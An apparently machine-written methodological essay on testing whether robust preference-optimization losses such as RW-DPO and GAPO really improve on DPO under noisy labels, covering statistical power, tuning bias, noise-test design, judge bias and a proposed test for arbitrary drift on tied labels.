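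For online training over many rounds, it is reasonable to combine clipping with a KL penalty. *Proximal Preference Optimization* (2026) argues for this combination when training on preference pairs. Its method clips the ratio between the policy and a recent snapshot to limit each update, and uses a KL penalty to a fixed reference to limit cumulative drift. Because clipping only loosely limits each update, the developer should also measure the actual KL after each one.

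Limiting the size of each step works less well than penalizing distance from a fixed reference. To keep the odds between two equal responses below 10 to 1 after nine rounds, each round could shift the log-odds by at most 0.26 if the same errors repeat, or about 0.77 if the errors are random. Limits that tight would slow the learning of real preferences. A penalty on total distance from the reference lets the policy move further where a consistent reward justifies it, while pulling tied responses back towards their original odds.

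Whichever reference model the loss uses, the developer should keep a copy of the original model and, after every round, compute the log-odds on held-out ties relative to that copy. If the typical size of these log-odds grows with the square root of the number of rounds, the errors are probably random. If it grows in proportion to the number of rounds, the same error is probably recurring, and the developer should look for a bias in the labels before training further.

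## Testing whether a method made training more reliable

A new loss can beat plain DPO without making training any more reliable. Its developers may have tuned it more thoroughly or drawn a lucky random seed. If so, its advantage should be about as large on clean labels as on noisy ones, so a useful measure is

robustness gain = (method − DPO, noisy labels) − (method − DPO, clean labels)

where every score is a win rate against the same fixed opponent. In the experiments of Luo and colleagues, RW-DPO led DPO by 2.8 points with clean labels and by 20.6 with 30 per cent of them flipped. The robustness gain is therefore 17.8 points, far too large to put down to better tuning on clean data.

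DPO may still be able to cope with this noise without a new loss. Every run used a β of 0.01, which ties the policy only loosely to the reference model. The researchers used a run with flipped labels to choose RW-DPO's main setting but did not tune DPO's β, and a larger β might have given DPO some of the same protection.

Comparing methods at equal KL tests whether a new method does more than keep the model closer to its reference. Suppose a new loss wins 62 per cent of comparisons at a KL of 6, while DPO at its usual β wins 58 per cent at a KL of 15. If DPO also wins 62 per cent at a KL of 6, a larger β or an earlier stop would have done as well as the new loss. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) plots reward gain against KL for every run in its sweeps of DPO, PPO and GRPO, and *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) compares DPO,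 TR-DPO and its own method in the same way.

### How much chance can explain

A win rate near 50 per cent measured on n prompts has a standard error of √(0.25/n), which is 5.6 percentage points on 80 prompts, 1.8 on the 805 prompts of AlpacaEval 2 and 1.1 on 2,000. With 805 prompts, a method has to win about 53.5 per cent of comparisons before a 95 per cent confidence interval excludes 50. A developer needs about 4,900 prompts to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true gain of 2 points.

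Small benchmarks also make it easier to pick one that flatters the method. *PLC-DPO* reports its main noise test on the 80 Vicuna prompts. When trained on clean labels, the same 1.5-billion-parameter model had a win rate against DPO of 66.9 per cent on Vicuna, its highest on seven benchmarks, and 52.5 per cent on UltraFeedback prompts.

Testing on more prompts does not reduce variation between training runs. In *Learning Where It Matters*, Cho, Kim and Kim (2026) trained Mistral-7B with SimPO on three seeds and got length-adjusted win rates of 30.4, 30.9 and 33.0 per cent. Their own method, GAPO, averaged 34.5 per cent on the same seeds. GAPO beat SimPO on every seed, but the main results table uses the seed they had used while developing GAPO, on which it scored 35.7 per cent, higher than on any of the three fresh seeds.

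Testing many methods raises the risk of a false success further. If 20 methods are no better than DPO and each gets an independent test with a 5 per cent chance of a false success, the chance of at least one false success is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64 per cent. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5 per cent by the number of tests, which keeps the overall chance at or below 5 per cent. In practice the tests are not independent because they share one set of DPO runs. If those runs happen to go badly, all 20 methods look better.

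### Giving every method the same search

*The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2025) shows how much tuning can matter. ORPO and ASFT, two of the losses studied, originally had no β, which amounts to fixing it at 1. Tuning β raised ORPO's win rate on the TL;DR summaries by 7.0 points and ASFT's by 43.4.

They then tuned eight losses with the same search, over at least six values of β and four learning rates, and concluded that the alternatives did about as well as DPO or worse. The only difference that remained was on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, where the four losses that compare winner with loser beat the four that score each response separately (permutation test, p = 0.014, the smallest value possible with two groups of four). On the TL;DR summaries, seven of the eight losses won between 90 and 93 per cent of comparisons,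 so that task was too easy to distinguish them.

A method can appear better than another simply because more of its settings were tried. Suppose all settings are equally good and the scores have independent errors with a standard deviation of 1.8 points. The best of 24 settings will look about 3.5 points better than average, compared with 1.5 points for the best of three. Choosing settings on one set of prompts and reporting results on another removes this bias, though a wider search can still find a setting that really is better.

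The methods being compared should also get the same amount of computation. GAPO takes about twice as long per step as SimPO, so Cho and colleagues trained SimPO for a second epoch. SimPO then reached 33.0 per cent, still below the 35.7 per cent that GAPO reached after one epoch.

### Twenty losses on one task

Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, ran the largest controlled comparison of DPO variants described here. Li trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 Instruct model with plain DPO and with each of 19 alternatives, using five seeds per method. The preference pairs were ones the model had generated from GSM8K's training problems, and only the loss differed between methods. Li measured accuracy on GSM8K's 1,319 test problems and compared each alternative with DPO using Welch's t-test, with a corrected significance threshold of 0.05/19, or about 0.0026.

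| Method | Accuracy | Standard deviation | p-value against DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| ORPO | 53.9% | 0.6 | 0.013 |
| DPOP | 53.6% | 1.8 | 0.019 |
| IPO | 52.4% | 0.8 | 0.061 |
| Conservative DPO | 50.7% | 1.9 | 0.49 |
| DPO | 49.8% | 2.3 | |
| SimPO | 38.2% | 2.1 | below 0.0001 |

None of the alternatives beat DPO after the correction, and SimPO was significantly worse. Without the correction, ORPO and DPOP would have counted as improvements.

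The study could have missed sizeable gains. Li states that five seeds give an 80 per cent chance of detecting a gain of 1 point, but the reported spread is too large for that. If an alternative varies as much as DPO did, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of 1.4 points. An observed gain would have to exceed about 4.3 standard errors, or 6 points, to pass the corrected threshold.

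The seeds were also less independent than they looked. Li's code never passed the seed to the PyTorch component that shuffles the data, and 12 of the 20 methods ended with exactly the same loss on all five seeds. Li fixed the fault and reran five methods with three seeds each. Every IPO run then scored higher than every DPO run, by 3.2 points on average. Three seeds are too few to establish that IPO is better, but the result makes it hard to conclude that the choice of loss matters little.

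Li's study was also limited in scope, since it used each method's published default settings, one model family and one main task. *PORT* (2024) partly addresses the concern about default settings, because it tuned IPO, KTO and ORPO separately on GSM8K and still found none better than DPO. The ranking also changed with model size. With 7 billion parameters, SimPO scored 85.8 per cent and DPO 83.9.

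Li added no label noise, so the conservative and robust losses had no injected errors to correct. Li's result is therefore compatible with the large gains that Luo and colleagues found at a label-flip rate of 30 per cent. Together, the studies suggest that a developer with clean, checkable labels has little reason to replace DPO, and that evidence for a robust loss has to come from noisy data.

### Why random flips are an easy test

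Most noise tests flip labels at random, but real annotators make more mistakes when two responses are close in quality. Suppose that half the pairs in a dataset have a reward gap of 3 and half have a gap of 0.2. Under the Bradley-Terry model, annotators would pick the worse response in about 5 per cent of the clear pairs and 45 per cent of the close ones. About a quarter of all labels would be wrong, and about nine in ten of the errors would fall on close pairs. Flipping a quarter of the labels at random would put only about half of the errors on close pairs.

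A robust method can find label errors more easily on clear pairs, because the policy has learned from similar pairs that the label is wrong. Noise also does less harm on clear pairs. *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (2025) found that accuracy stayed high up to a higher flip rate when the winners and losers were further apart in the model's internal representation. With less separation, accuracy fell almost in proportion to the flip rate.

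Clustered errors may harm average quality less, since the wrongly chosen response is only slightly worse than the similar one it was compared with. They can still cause arbitrary drift, so win rate alone is a poor measure of the damage.

Labeling errors that depend on a feature of the responses are harder to correct. In simulations with a simple linear model, Luo and colleagues measured the angle between the true preference direction and the one each method learned. With random flips, the average angle was 22 degrees for both DPO and RW-DPO, although RW-DPO better estimated the strength of the preferences. With flips tied to an irrelevant feature, the average was 34 degrees for DPO and 32 for RW-DPO, compared with 9 for training on the correct labels.

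Cho and colleagues found a similar contrast in a 2.8-billion-parameter language model trained on helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. They flipped labels either at random or to favour shorter responses. GAPO gives less weight to pairs whose margin drops sharply after a small change to the model's parameters, and Dr.DPO is a 2024 loss designed for noisy labels. The table shows the share of test pairs that each model ranked correctly.

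| Flips | DPO | Dr.DPO | GAPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.3% | 66.2% | 66.8% |
| 20%, random | 62.9% | 64.2% | 64.9% |
| 20%, by length | 54.3% | 49.2% | 58.3% |
| 40%, random | 57.0% | 58.8% | 59.8% |
| 40%, by length | 52.0% | 44.9% | 52.0% |

Dr.DPO did better than DPO when preference labels were flipped at random, but worse when the flips depended on response length. A likely reason for the worse result is that Dr.DPO gives less weight to pairs with a high loss, which are often the correctly labelled ones when the errors share a bias.

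A noise test should include at least three conditions: random flips, flips concentrated on close pairs, and flips that favour one feature. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) makes flips more likely on pairs with small margins. *Preference-Guided Adaptation for Open-Vocabulary Semantic Segmentation via Prompt Disagreement* (2026), which concerns image segmentation, uses a simpler design for close pairs. It replaces the label with a coin toss in one condition and always reverses it in another, though no realistic annotator would be wrong every time. Ties should be tested in a separate condition. When *PLC-DPO* replaced up to 30 per cent of pairs with pairs of equally rated responses, its lead over DPO trained on the same data grew from 8.3 to 18.5 points.

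Tests on natural disagreement are rarer. In one, RE-PO beat DPO on MultiPref. *PLC-DPO* used the same dataset only to check its tie weight, which averaged 0.081 on unanimous pairs and 0.100 on pairs that most annotators called ties. Neither result shows how much of a gain comes from handling noise, because there is no clean version of the labels. A developer could approximate one with MultiPref by training each method once on the majority verdicts and once on a single verdict drawn at random for each pair, then computing the robustness gain between the two. Majority verdicts can share a bias, so this would measure only how well a method resists disagreement.

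### How a judge can hide drift

If the judge also labelled the training pairs, a policy gets a higher score for copying the judge's mistakes. A different judge can have the same problem if it shares a bias with the annotators. For example, if annotators slightly favour long answers and the policy drifts towards them, a judge that also favours long answers will score the drift as an improvement.

With 20 per cent of the UltraFeedback training labels flipped at random, GAPO had a raw win rate of 29.9 per cent on AlpacaEval 2 and Dr.DPO had 23.3 per cent. The length-adjusted win rates, which estimate the result for responses of equal length, were 27.8 and 27.4 per cent, so the adjustment removed nearly all of GAPO's lead. It doesn't correct for other aspects of style, such as headings or a confident tone.

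The size of a method's lead may also depend on the judge. When a reward model judged 7-billion-parameter models on AlpacaEval 2, PLC-DPO's win rate against DPO was 2.4 points higher than ROPO's. The lead was only a quarter of a point when Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged 200 of the responses, but that is too few to be sure that the lead shrank.

Scoring exact answers automatically avoids relying on a judge's taste, but it can reject correct answers because of their format. SimPO's first place among Li's 7-billion-parameter models depended on strict scoring. When the scorer accepted answers in any format, SimPO fell to 81.0 per cent and DPO rose to 85.0. Strict matching also nearly led Yuan to report a collapse that hadn't happened. Partway through training, it put accuracy on extracting fields from company filings at 62 per cent, but most of the supposed errors were differences such as "Item 1" for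 "1". Accepting those raised accuracy to 99 per cent.

A developer can guard against both problems by using two judges from different model families, reporting average length beside every win rate, and asking people to compare a sample of responses matched for length. A change in format may still matter to users, so it is better to report it separately than to count it as a change in ability.

### A proposal: redraw the tied labels

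The test proposed here would measure arbitrariness directly, which none of these scores does. A developer takes a dataset with known ties, assigns each tie a random winner, and trains a policy. The developer then redraws the winners of the ties and trains again, keeping the clear pairs, the data order and the seed the same. Any consistent difference between the two policies comes from the tie labels, which carry no information.

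In the closest published experiment, Chen and colleagues reversed every tied label and compared the win rates of the resulting policies. These win rates could be equal even if the policies had moved in opposite directions.

To measure the difference, the developer computes how far each policy has changed the log-odds on a set of held-out ties, relative to the reference. Each change is the sum of a part that both policies share and a part that depends on the draw. If the parts that depend on the draw are independent and average zero, then

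arbitrary share = average squared difference between the policies / (2 × average squared change from the reference)

The denominator includes a factor of 2 because both policies contribute random movement to the difference between them. If the typical change from the reference is 5 and the typical difference between the policies is 4, the arbitrary share is 4²/(2 × 5²) = 16/50, or 32 per cent.

The test needs a control for ordinary instability, since small differences can grow during training. A third run should use the first set of labels with a new seed. If it differs from the first run as much as the second does, the redrawn labels may not be the cause of the second run's difference. The developer should also check that a new seed changes the data order, because in Li's code it did not.

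A policy that stays identical to the reference model would pass this test perfectly, so methods need to be compared when they perform similarly on clear pairs. The test also can't detect a bias that both runs share, such as a preference for length learned from the clear pairs. It is practical with small models, since Li's 100 runs took about 30 GPU-hours altogether, but the result may not hold for larger ones.

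### Checking prompts unrelated to the training data

Preference training should leave most unrelated behaviour unchanged, so changes there are another sign of drift. Researchers have partly tested for such changes. Li tested the 1.5-billion-parameter models on three general benchmarks after training on mathematics, and every method's average stayed within 0.3 points of the starting model's. In these benchmarks the model chooses among given answers, so they may not reveal changes in what it writes unprompted. Yuan found the 30-point fall on the sorting task through a similar check.

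The wider version proposed here would use a fixed set of ordinary requests on topics outside the preference data. For each request, the developer would compare the policy with the reference on response length, refusals, agreement with a user's mistaken claim, and KL. Running the same requests through the policies trained on redrawn labels would show which differences depend on chance.

Yuan used equivalence testing to check whether behaviour stayed the same, because a small test can find "no significant difference" even when the change is large. The limits were fixed before the main runs. A task counts as preserved only if the whole 90 per cent confidence interval for the change lies within 5 points of zero. The extraction task met this criterion.

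On the tool-call task, accuracy fell by 3.5 points. The spread across the eight seeds gives an interval of about −4.6 to −2.5, which is inside the limits. The task still failed because the interval that allowed for variation among its 160 test items was wider and extended beyond them. Developers who want to claim that a behaviour survived training therefore need enough prompts as well as enough seeds.
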